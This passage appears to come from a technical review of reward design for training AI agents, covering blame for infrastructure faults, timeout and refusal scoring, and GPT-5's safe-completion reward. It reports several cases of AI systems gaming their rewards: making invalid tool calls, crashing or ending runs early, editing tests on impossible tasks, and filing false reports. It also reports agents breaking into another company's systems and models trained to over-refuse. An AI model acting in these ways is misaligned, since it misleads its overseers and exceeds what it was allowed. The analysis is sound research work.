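The entry on spreading corruption protects the runs that suffer the damage. As worded, it could also spare the run that caused it.

The trainer drops runs with genuine server faults before it computes the group average. An agent can't learn to avoid these faults, so dropping the runs removes no useful pressure, whereas dropping truncated outputs before averaging removes the pressure to finish in time.

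Counting server faults as failures would do the most damage late in training, when the agent almost always succeeds. Suppose 31 of 32 runs pass and a server fault ends the other. If that run scores 0, its advantage is −5.57, while each successful run gets +0.18. In the last step of CANOPY's training, the average reward was 0.997, so only about nine of the 2,880 runs failed. If 1% of runs had hit server faults and scored 0, that would have added about 29 false failures, and most of the remaining training signal would have come from the servers.

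### Errors in attribution and missing counts

Pu and colleagues describe their attribution rule as a heuristic and know of no way to make it exact, because the agent's code runs among the environment's own processes. Each kind of mistake has a known effect:

- If the agent crashes a server and the software blames the server, the trainer drops a deserved failure. The results look too good, and the agent doesn't learn to avoid the behaviour.
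- If a server fails and the software blames the agent, the run gets an undeserved 0, and the results look too bad.

The net bias depends on which mistake is more common, which nobody measured. The first mistake is the one an agent could exploit, by crashing the server when it expects to fail the task, much as some agents have learned to end runs early on purpose.

Pu and colleagues also didn't record how many runs the trainer dropped. They would have liked to retrain the model with every dropped run scored as a failure, to put an upper limit on the effect of dropping them. Their logs show that no run was lost because text generation aborted, but that doesn't rule out losses from faults in the AppWorld servers.

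Figures from SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long software tasks, suggest that such faults can be common. Of 746 failed trials, 141 were failures of the harness, the software that runs the agent, so counting every failed trial against the model would have been wrong 19% of the time. The rate in a training system could be quite different, and finding it would require a count.

### From 47 to 74 after stabilising the servers

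Before Pu and colleagues stabilised their servers, training runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks completed. Comparable runs afterwards reached 73 to 74%. That gain of about 26 points is larger than the effect of any change they tested to the training method. The most harmful of those changes, splitting each batch into two updates, lowered the score by 17.4 points.

The whole gain can't be credited to the attribution rule, because CANOPY also limited each server process's memory, restarted unhealthy processes and kept the data of different runs apart. These measures prevent faults, so fewer runs are lost. They also reduce silent corruption, in which a run appears to finish normally but fails its tests because the app data was damaged. An attribution rule can't correct the scores of these runs, because the fault goes undetected.

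Pu and colleagues say they can't separate the benefit of fewer false failures from the benefit of fewer lost runs. They describe the earlier and later runs only as "otherwise-similar" and "comparable", so other differences may have contributed. A cleaner test would inject faults into the stabilised servers at a known rate, then train one model with the affected runs scored 0 and another with them dropped.

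### −0.2 for leaving nothing to test

Pu and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair software, with a different reward:

- 1 for a patch that passes the tests
- 0 for a patch that fails them
- −0.2 for a crash, a timeout, no patch, or a patch that can't be applied to the code

The break-even confidence is (−0.2 − 0) / (1 − 0) = −20%, so submitting a patch always scores higher than submitting nothing, even if the patch has no chance of passing. By contrast, TruthRL scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer on factual questions.

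The effect on training depends on whether any patch in the group passes. The table gives the advantages for two groups of 16 runs, the group size used here. In each group, four runs leave nothing to test. The other twelve runs produce four passing patches and eight failing ones in the first group, and twelve failing patches in the second.

| Result | Reward | Advantage when four pass | Advantage when none pass |
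|---|---|---|---|
| Patch passes | 1 | +1.71 | – |
| Patch fails | 0 | −0.43 | +0.58 |
| Nothing to test | −0.2 | −0.85 | −1.73 |

When no patch in a group passes, training reinforces the wrong patches, just as it reinforces short wrong answers when truncated outputs score lower. Normalisation again cancels the size of the penalty in such a group, so −0.01 would have the same effect as −0.2.

This order makes some sense for software. A test suite can easily reject a bad patch, while an empty submission never fixes anything. On a benchmark that counts both as failures, a bad patch scores no worse than an empty submission. But a developer who reviews each patch by hand may prefer "I couldn't fix this" to a plausible patch that doesn't work. The rule gives that honest message the same −0.2 as a crash, and the agent could avoid the penalty by changing a comment in the code.

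Pu and colleagues argue that the penalty separates producing nothing to test from producing a wrong patch, without giving partial credit for the patch's content. That is true, although it does reward the model for producing any patch at all. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, but the team didn't train a version without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

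The penalty also makes misattribution worse, since a server fault blamed on the agent would score below a wrong patch. Pu and colleagues describe their attribution rule in detail only for the AppWorld servers. In the final SWE-bench test, they couldn't obtain the software images for five of the 500 problems and counted all five as failures. That lowers the reported score by at most one percentage point, but a wrongly recorded failure in training does more harm because it changes the model.

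### MACO-RL's rules for four kinds of task

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on office work, bug repair, terminal tasks and feature development at the same time. The reward depends on the kind of task and how the run ends. In the table, r is the grader's score for the work.

| How the run ends | Office tasks | Other tasks | Used in training? |
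|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | r | r | Yes |
| Over the limit on time, steps or context | 0 | 0.8r | Yes |
| Infrastructure failure | 0 | 0 | No |

An infrastructure failure is recorded as 0, but the trainer leaves the run out of both the update and the average that it compares other runs with. SWE-Master makes the same exception for containers that fail to start, which is an easier case because the agent hasn't yet done anything that could have caused the failure.

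Office tasks rarely need a long run, so Zhang and colleagues treat an overrun on them as a likely sign of repeated or invalid tool calls. On other tasks, the grader tests the unfinished work and reduces the score by 20%. An agent whose patch has a 40% chance of passing therefore benefits from working until it hits the limit only if the extra work raises that chance above 50%. Under SWE-Master's half credit, the chance would have to rise above 80%.

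A run can time out because the agent took too long or because the servers were busy, but MACO-RL counts a timeout as the agent's overrun. The usual limit is an hour. On the coding and terminal tasks, once at least 80% of the runs in a group have finished, the system stops any remaining run that has reached 40 minutes, so the limit also depends on how quickly the other runs finish. Partial credit reduces the harm when the agent isn't to blame, since a good patch still earns 0.8.

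### iCoder-27B's closed list

*Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes iCoder-27B, a model that writes hardware designs and GPU programs. An AI agent ran its training, using procedures and limits set by human experts. Early on, infrastructure failures scored 0, which made a broken grader look like a weakness of the model.

The agent's solution was a closed list of infrastructure errors. The system retries after an error on the list and counts any other failure against the model. If the retry also produces no verdict, the system records −1 as a marker, not a penalty, and the trainer removes the output.

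Suppose a group contains one correct design, one wrong design and two outputs without a verdict. The table compares three ways of handling the missing verdicts.

| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove them before averaging | +1 | −1 | – |
| Replace them with the group average | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Treat −1 as a real reward | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

Replacing them with the average makes the rewards look less spread out than they are, which exaggerates the other advantages. Treating the marker as a real reward is worse, because it reinforces the wrong design.

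With a closed list, a failure whose cause is unclear usually counts against the model. A new kind of server fault scores 0 until somebody adds it to the list, but the model has fewer ways to escape a deserved failure. Yang and colleagues also accept the listed errors only from a trusted channel that the model's output can't trigger. That separation is easier for iCoder than for CANOPY, because iCoder submits a finished piece of code rather than working inside the environment for dozens of turns. Even so, some causes are hard to tell apart. The researchers say that a simulation timeout can prevent a verdict, but a faulty hardware design can also make a simulation hang.

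Crashes can also produce false passes. Some hardware test programs stopped before finishing their checks, and an early version of the grader gave the designs full marks because there was no failure message. The final version requires an explicit message that the design passed.

iCoder still uses graded rewards like CodeRL's for GPU programs. A program that doesn't compile gets 0.05, one that compiles but gives wrong results gets 0.2, and a correct one gets 0.5, or 1 if it is more than 5% faster than the reference. A program gets 0 if the grader catches it cheating. Hardware designs get only 0 or 1, because successful compilation is weak evidence that a design behaves correctly.

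### Penalties for failed tool calls

Failures within a run raise the same question of blame. In MACO-RL's office tasks, a language model helped grade the work and was too lenient about malformed tool calls. At step 93 of training, one run received full marks even though the software had rejected 90 malformed calls over 144 turns. By step 95, the software was rejecting calls in every office run used in training, on 94% of turns, and the reward collapsed.

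Zhang and colleagues went back to earlier checkpoints and made three repairs in turn:

1. They deducted 0.1 for each malformed call, with a minimum reward of 0. Training deteriorated again by step 146.
2. They halved the token budget and cut the turn limit from 150 to 50. The reward collapsed again at step 187.
3. They ended the run with a reward of 0 at the first malformed call. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270.

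The minimum score of 0 may explain why the first repair was too weak, since more malformed calls can't lower the score of a run that is already going to get 0. The third repair kept the earlier safeguards, so it's unclear whether it would have worked alone.

Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, penalise the turn in which an error occurs instead of the whole run. (Muon is an optimiser, the part of the training software that turns gradients into parameter changes.) An invalid action, or any of a set of tool, command, session and execution errors, triggers a penalty of −0.5, and a separate penalty discourages long responses. They cap the combined penalty at −0.25 per turn and add it to the advantage of every token the agent wrote in that turn. One tool error already reaches the cap, so making the same response too long adds no further penalty.

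Penalising individual turns avoids punishing good work in the rest of the run, but it doesn't identify who caused the error. A session can fail because of the server, and a command that returns an error may be a sensible way to reproduce a bug. Ruan and colleagues leave a run unscored if an infrastructure failure interrupts its final tests, but they don't describe a similar exception for errors during the run. Their full method had higher success rates in training than the baselines, but they don't report the effect of the tool-error penalty separately.

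### Belayer: restoring the run

Dropping a run wastes the work done before the fault, and it's only possible if somebody notices that the run was spoiled. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an injected out-of-memory error reached the model as ordinary output. The model treated it as part of the task and changed its next action, so it never exposed the real bug. A rule that acts only on runs without a verdict would miss this fault, because the run can still finish normally and receive a score.

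Belayer restores the run instead of scoring the failure. While the model is writing its next response, the system can pause the container and save its files, its running programs and the conversation so far. After a crash, it starts a new container from the latest complete checkpoint, and the model continues from there. The model writes new actions because repeating the old ones could be unsafe. For example, a command that adds a line to a file might add it twice.

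Saving after every action would be slow, so Belayer compares the expected loss of work with the delay a checkpoint would cause. When the researchers crashed containers with a probability of 1% per step, restarting each affected run from the beginning increased the time needed to generate the runs by 48.7%, compared with 1.5% for Belayer. In a separate test with scripted actions, they interrupted 593 runs at random moments, and every one recovered to the same final state as an uninterrupted run.

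Belayer doesn't cover silent corruption or changes to services outside the container. It also doesn't remove the need to determine whether the agent or the server caused a crash. If the agent's command crashed the container, restoring the checkpoint gives the agent another attempt without a penalty. If a risky command crashes the container half the time, the finished run will contain only an attempt that didn't crash, so training may reinforce the command without counting the crashes.

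## Agents that scored better by stopping, stalling or crashing

An agent that can retry without penalty after its own crash loses nothing by crashing. Under some scoring rules it would gain, because the crash scores higher than the failure it replaces. Game-playing programs, evolved software and language models have all scored better by stopping, stalling or crashing something.

### Zero for ending an episode

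Many reinforcement learning systems reward an agent at every step and add up the rewards over an episode, which is one complete attempt. The agent gets no more rewards after the episode ends, so ending it is implicitly worth 0. Ending therefore scores better than continuing when the remaining rewards would add up to less than 0.

Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 10 for reaching its goal, which it can do in 20 steps. It can also quit after one step or wander until the 100-step limit.

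| Reward per step | Quit after 1 step | Reach the goal in 20 | Wander for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | **−1** | −10 | −100 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | **+8** | −10 |
| 0 | 0 | **+10** | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | +30 | **+100** |

An agent that loses a point per step scores best by quitting, and one that earns a point per step scores best by stalling. These two rewards differ only by a constant added to every step. When a model gives a single answer, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the break-even confidence. But when an agent takes many steps, longer episodes include the constant more times, so it can change which behaviour scores best.

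Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this bias in imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for behaving like an expert. One common reward formula never goes below zero. In their example, the expert moves from a start to a midpoint and then to the goal. The formula gives about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the second and 0 for going backwards. If each later step counts 1% less than the one before, the expert's route earns 0.77. Going back to the start once before reaching the goal earns 1.06, so the agent scores higher by delaying its arrival. The direct route would score higher only if the first move earned less than about 2% as much as the second.

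Another common formula never gives a positive reward, so an agent can score higher by ending the episode early. A third can give positive or negative rewards, but tends to give negative ones early in training, when the agent's behaviour is easy to distinguish from the expert's. Agents trained with it often learned to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

To fix this, the researchers treated the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward, which continues after the episode. If every step carries a penalty of 1 and the end state also carries a penalty of 1 per step, quitting no longer avoids the penalty.

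The implicit zero can also make an agent avoid endings it should accept. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes training an agent under an expert who could trigger an emergency stop. When a stop ended the episode, the agent learned to avoid stops above all else and its success rate collapsed, even with the added reward set to zero at every step. The remedy was to keep counting the estimated value of the next state when a stop occurred, as Pardo and colleagues had proposed for time limits.

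### A game of Tetris left on pause

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that played Nintendo games without knowing their rules. The program used a short recording of human play to find places in the console's memory where the values generally rose, then searched for button presses that made those values rise further. Its score created the same kind of incentive, although the program didn't train a model.

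In Tetris, placing a piece earns a few points immediately, which probably explains why the program stacked pieces as they came and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it that way.

The score counted rising memory values and had no separate term for winning or losing. Pausing may even have raised the score. Murphy suggests this for another game, Bubble Bobble, because values such as the position in the music keep advancing during a pause.

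The program could pause because the human player had pressed the same button to get through the menus. Disabling the button during play would have prevented this, but Murphy disliked the idea of a blacklist. Pausing was useful in Bubble Bobble, where the program waited about a thousand frames (17 seconds of play) until its random search found a sequence that killed three monsters. A time limit after which an unfinished game scores the same as a lost one would have removed the benefit of pausing in Tetris and still allowed a short pause.

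### Tic-tac-toe opponents that ran out of memory

The next player won by crashing its opponents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs by copying the best-scoring ones with random changes. One story comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board.

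One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately playing on a square an enormous distance away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

The score counted a win by forfeit the same as a win by five in a row. The program that crashed also took the blame, even when its opponent had caused the crash. CANOPY faces the same attribution problem with servers. Limiting how far a move could be from the existing pieces would have removed the gain. Cancelling every match that ended in a crash would also have removed it, but a program about to lose could then have avoided the loss by crashing.

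Lehman and colleagues describe several other programs that benefited from doing nothing:

| What happened | What the score counted | What would remove the gain |
|---|---|---|
| A program meant to sort numbers returned an empty list. | Whether the output was out of order | Checking that every input number is in the output |
| Programs slept forever. | Processor time, which sleeping doesn't use | Limiting elapsed time |
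| Digital organisms stopped reproducing during a test. | Reproduction rate in the test, which removed mutants faster than their parents | Comparing each organism with its ancestors outside the test |

The researcher eventually used the last remedy. Making the test inputs resemble the normal environment had helped only partly. Certain tasks sped up reproduction, and organisms then evolved to perform them only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance and reproduced faster afterwards.

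### Full marks for an empty run

The empty-list mistake also occurs in benchmarks for language models. τ-bench tests customer-service agents largely by checking the final state of a database. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should decline and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returned immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that attempted every airline task and passed a third of them would therefore have scored lower than one that did nothing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) still found 5 of 115 retail tasks that an empty run would pass. Requiring the agent to tell the customer its decision would distinguish a correct refusal from silence.

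In training, such a gap can teach a model to exploit it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding models learned to end test runs early, and the grader marked those runs as passing. A stricter grader, used only to audit the results, counted a missing result as a failure.

### Composer's broken tool calls

A model can learn to give non-answers even when they don't earn a good score. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Composer model partly on users' reactions to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company at first discarded examples containing an invalid tool call. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

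Masking gives coding agents the same incentive to time out when they expect to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Counting every question as a failure would have been the wrong fix, because asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. The post includes no figures for how common either behavior became and no explanation of how the second fix works.

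### ImpossibleBench's exit for broken tasks

Stopping is sometimes the correct behaviour, such as when a coding task is impossible as set. The agent can then keep failing, cheat, or report the problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat on such tasks and whether giving them an explicit option to stop reduces cheating.

Researchers altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. In one version, they changed a single expected value, so that a function whose correct output was 2 had to return 3. In the other, they kept the original check and added a second one that contradicted it. The instructions gave the written task priority over the tests and prohibited editing the tests, so any pass counted as cheating.

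OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with the contradictory tests added, and the older o3 cheated on 49%. The prompt told the models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, but the software gave them no way to end the run. It reported each failed submission and let them try again, up to ten times. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated submissions raised cheating from 33% to 38% and honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

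The researchers then let the models request human intervention by submitting a fixed phrase, which ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about half the time without it.

Stricter prompt wording also reduced cheating, but how much depended on the tasks. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, a much smaller reduction than the exit produced.

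A model that asked for help on every task would have a cheating rate of 0%. Zhong and colleagues therefore also offered this exit on the original, solvable tasks, and found that performance fell relatively little. But they only tested existing models. GPT-5 and o3 got no reward for using the exit, so the results don't show how often they would use it after training that rewarded them for it.

### Reporting a fault and continuing to work

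*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on nine programming problems. The problems were solvable, but faulty checkers or test data could reject correct programs. Some runs included a tool for reporting faults, a written policy against cheating, or both. Cheating meant hard-coding answers or changing the test files.

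| What the model had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

The models solved 50.6% of the problems with nothing extra and 52.5% with both, a difference that could be chance. They filed 154 reports, 153 of which identified the actual fault, and they cheated in only two of those runs. The model that reported most often worked longer in runs where it filed a report, so it wasn't using the tool to give up.

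With both measures in place, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and Google's two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. One of the Gemini models cheated more when it had only the reporting tool than it had before. The prompts also told models that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of being told to use it. The experiment used only nine problems from one benchmark, so its results may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

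### What separates a useful exit from an exploitable one

Gomez notes that OpenAI wants to train models to use exits. In an internal OpenAI security evaluation, agents given impossible tasks looked for workarounds and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI platform. OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of the patterns that contributed, and proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

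When agents can earn reward by exiting a task, the score for exiting matters as much as the score for "I don't know". A fixed reward would encourage agents to exit any task they expected to fail. A better rule rewards exiting only when the task is broken, but this rule can also fail.

Let a solution and a correct report each score 1, a failed attempt 0, and a false report −f. The agent believes that the task is broken with probability b, and would solve a sound version with probability s. Reporting earns b − (1 − b)f on average, while an honest attempt earns (1 − b)s. Reporting therefore pays when

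b > (s + f) / (1 + s + f).

| Chance of solving a sound task | False report scores 0 | False report scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Report if b exceeds 5% | Report if b exceeds 51% |
| 80% | Report if b exceeds 44% | Report if b exceeds 64% |

Without a penalty for false reports, an agent facing a very hard task does best to report it as broken on the slightest suspicion. With a penalty of 1, the agent does better by reporting the task only if it thinks the task is more likely broken than sound.

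Reporting a broken task also has to score higher on average than cheating. If the grader accepts a cheat 90% of the time and a detected cheat scores 0, cheating scores 0.9 on average. An agent that is 80% sure the task is broken averages only 0.6 by reporting it under the stricter rule, so rewarding honest reports can't replace a grader that catches most cheats.

To apply either rule, the trainer must know which tasks are broken. That is known for deliberately altered tasks like those in ImpossibleBench, though a model might learn to recognise only that kind of alteration. In other settings, a program can check each decision to stop. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator to inspect and revise its own pictures. The generator loses 0.5 if it stops while a verifier still rejects the picture.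 It doesn't receive that penalty if it uses all three revisions, so the rule favours another attempt over giving up early.

Composer could exploit broken calls because they removed the failure from training and left nothing to check. A fault report, by contrast, makes a specific claim that a person or program can verify. Verification matters more when agents compete. Gomez cites experiments by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate their competitors.

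## GPT-5: grading refusals by safety and helpfulness

A safety refusal is harder to check than a fault report, which a developer can compare with the code. Whether the refusal was right depends on what the user would have done with the answer. A refusal also differs from "I don't know", which makes sense when the model is likely to be wrong. The model may know the answer to a dangerous request, and a correct answer does more harm than a wrong one. Much of that harm falls on people outside the conversation, so the user's rating is a poor basis for the reward.

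The break-even calculation still works with different quantities. Suppose an answer is worth B to an honest user and costs other people H if the user is malicious, and the chance of malice is m. If a refusal counts as 0, answering pays when (1 − m) × B exceeds m × H, which means

m < B / (B + H)

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, answering is worthwhile only when the chance that the request is malicious is below 1%. Both the benefit and the harm depend on how much detail the answer contains, so a general explanation can be worth giving when full instructions aren't.

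### Evasive replies in early preference training

Early preference training did little to encourage that middle course. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of replies. When a request was harmful, the workers often preferred evasive replies, so the model learned to be evasive. In *Constitutional AI*, published later that year, the same group aimed for a model that explained its objections instead. They told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

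OpenAI then developed Rule-Based Rewards for GPT-4. This method splits a safety policy into clauses and scores replies against them. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents the GPT-5 method as the next step.

A badly balanced reward can still teach a model to refuse too much. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the scores for one that its designers made lopsided on purpose:

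| Prompt | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

Refusing an ambiguous prompt always scores higher than answering it. A model that can't tell whether a prompt is benign or risky also does better to refuse unless it is more than two-thirds sure the prompt is benign. A second version of the reward cut the score for refusing an ambiguous prompt to −0.2, so answering scored higher.

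### How safe-completion scores a reply

OpenAI trained its earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent a request suggested. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how easily wording could change that decision. They asked o3, a model trained this way, for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. It answered a neutrally worded request in full but refused a blunter request for the same information.

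Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. The model first imitates examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply on two scales from 0 to 1:

- **Safety (s)** is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline, less serious violations.
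- **Helpfulness (h)** is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's underlying goals and well-being through safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

The reward is h × s. Yuan and colleagues don't publish typical scores, so the numbers below are invented to show how the formula scores different replies to the fireworks question.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
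|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that points to safety standards and offers a checklist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| General explanation without any figures | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Explanation with a few of the figures | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Full specification, which the policy forbids | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a reply with a safety score of 0 gets 0 however helpful it is. Adding them would give the forbidden specification 1, close to the bare refusal's 1.1 and not far below the 1.5 for the refusal with a checklist. The formula also gives higher scores to refusals that offer useful alternatives. If four outputs all refuse a harmful request, a reward based only on refusing correctly gives each the same score, and the model learns nothing from the group.

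A weakness of the product is that it can't fall below 0, so a severe violation loses only the reward that a safe reply would have earned. Suppose the grader might give the full specification a safety score of either 1 or 0. If the only alternative is the bare refusal, answering in full has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of passing is above 10%. That threshold rises to 50% if the checklist refusal is available, and to 70% if the general explanation is. The incentive to be safe therefore depends on how generously the grader scores the safe alternatives.

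A response with a small violation can also get a higher reward than a fully compliant one. If the grader gave the explanation with a few figures a safety score of 0.8 instead of 0.6, its reward would be 0.72, slightly above that of the fully compliant explanation. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the policy, but multiplying the two scores lets greater helpfulness make up for some loss of safety.

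OpenAI changed the policy as well as the reward. The old rule on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse requests that sought, or came close to seeking, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new rule, the model considers whether its reply would make harmful action materially easier. It may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not targeted instructions. If users say outright that they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

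### Safer and more helpful replies

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, although those models differ in many other respects.

The tests used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use, meaning the information could serve either purpose. It also marked each reply safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

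In the controlled experiment, safe-completion made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the rating scale, which gives 1 to a bare refusal and 3 to a refusal with concrete alternatives. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on every kind of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

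In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model did worse in one area, giving unsafe replies slightly more often to malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think most of these extra failures were minor violations, which can still earn reward when the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied.

The remaining failures were generally less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model could lower that percentage just by committing more trivial violations, but the researchers found a similar shift on the main set of prompts when they counted all replies, including safe ones.

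Human reviewers then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which reply.

| Model | Rated safe | More helpful of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The share of replies that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half between o3 and GPT-5. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. This is the best evidence for the method, because these judgements don't come from a grader that applies the policy used in training. But reviewers without specialist knowledge could miss a technical detail that makes an answer dangerous. The controlled experiment changed both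 the imitation examples and the reward, so it tests the whole method, not the reward formula alone.

### Qwen's penalty for refusing

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares a reward based only on safety with one that also counts helpfulness. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts and used a second model, Qwen3Guard, to check both its reasoning and its final reply, whereas OpenAI's reward covers only the reply. The safety-only reward was 1 if the reasoning and the reply were both safe and 0 otherwise. The other reward was a helpfulness score, capped at −5 for a refusal and −10 for unsafe content.

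The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. These results are percentages for the model without extended reasoning. Two other models judged safety.

| Training | Safe, judged by a large Qwen model | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Safety only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Safety, helpfulness and refusal penalty | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |

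If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the safety-only model must have refused at least 64% of the benign ones. The second reward almost eliminated refusals, but one judge found 13.5% of the replies unsafe and the other found 1.9%. The judges had agreed almost perfectly about the model that refused nearly everything, because a refusal is easy to recognise as safe. When a reply engages with a harmful request, the judge has to assess its content, and safe-completion training depends on getting many such judgements right.

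Qwen's second reward penalises refusals even though every training prompt is harmful. The model therefore has to give a safe reply that the refusal detector doesn't flag. That reply could be a useful alternative or a vague change of subject, and only the helpfulness score distinguishes the two.

### Disputes over what counts as harm

The fireworks example shows how much the grading depends on the policy. GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to write a checklist for suppliers. For a licensed technician, this is less useful than o3's full answer. GPT-5's response is an improvement only if the risk from other users outweighs that loss. OpenAI judged that it does, and the grader applies OpenAI's policy.

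The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, claims that safe-completion prevents unsafe output less effectively than refusals did, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). CCDH sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drug use to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. It judged 53% of GPT-5's replies harmful, against 43% of GPT-4o's, as Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*.

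The test can't establish that, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in far more than this reward. The gap is also small for 120 prompts. If the replies were independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that the test predated an update in early October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced undesirable replies about mental distress by 65 to 80%.

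CCDH also found that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The reward may have more to do with this finding. Giving credit for safe alternatives favors responses that end with an offer of further help, though nobody has shown that this caused the difference.

A user might also combine several partial answers, each general enough to earn a safety score of 1, and learn something the policy would have withheld. Scoring replies one at a time can't prevent this, especially if the user asks in separate conversations, and Yuan and colleagues don't measure it. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's account of training one model to attack another, includes attacks that build up over several turns. Its defending model still earns reward by completing the request safely or refusing. But those attacks end in a harmful request within one conversation,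 which is easier to catch than fragments collected from many conversations.

### Over-refusal in 2026

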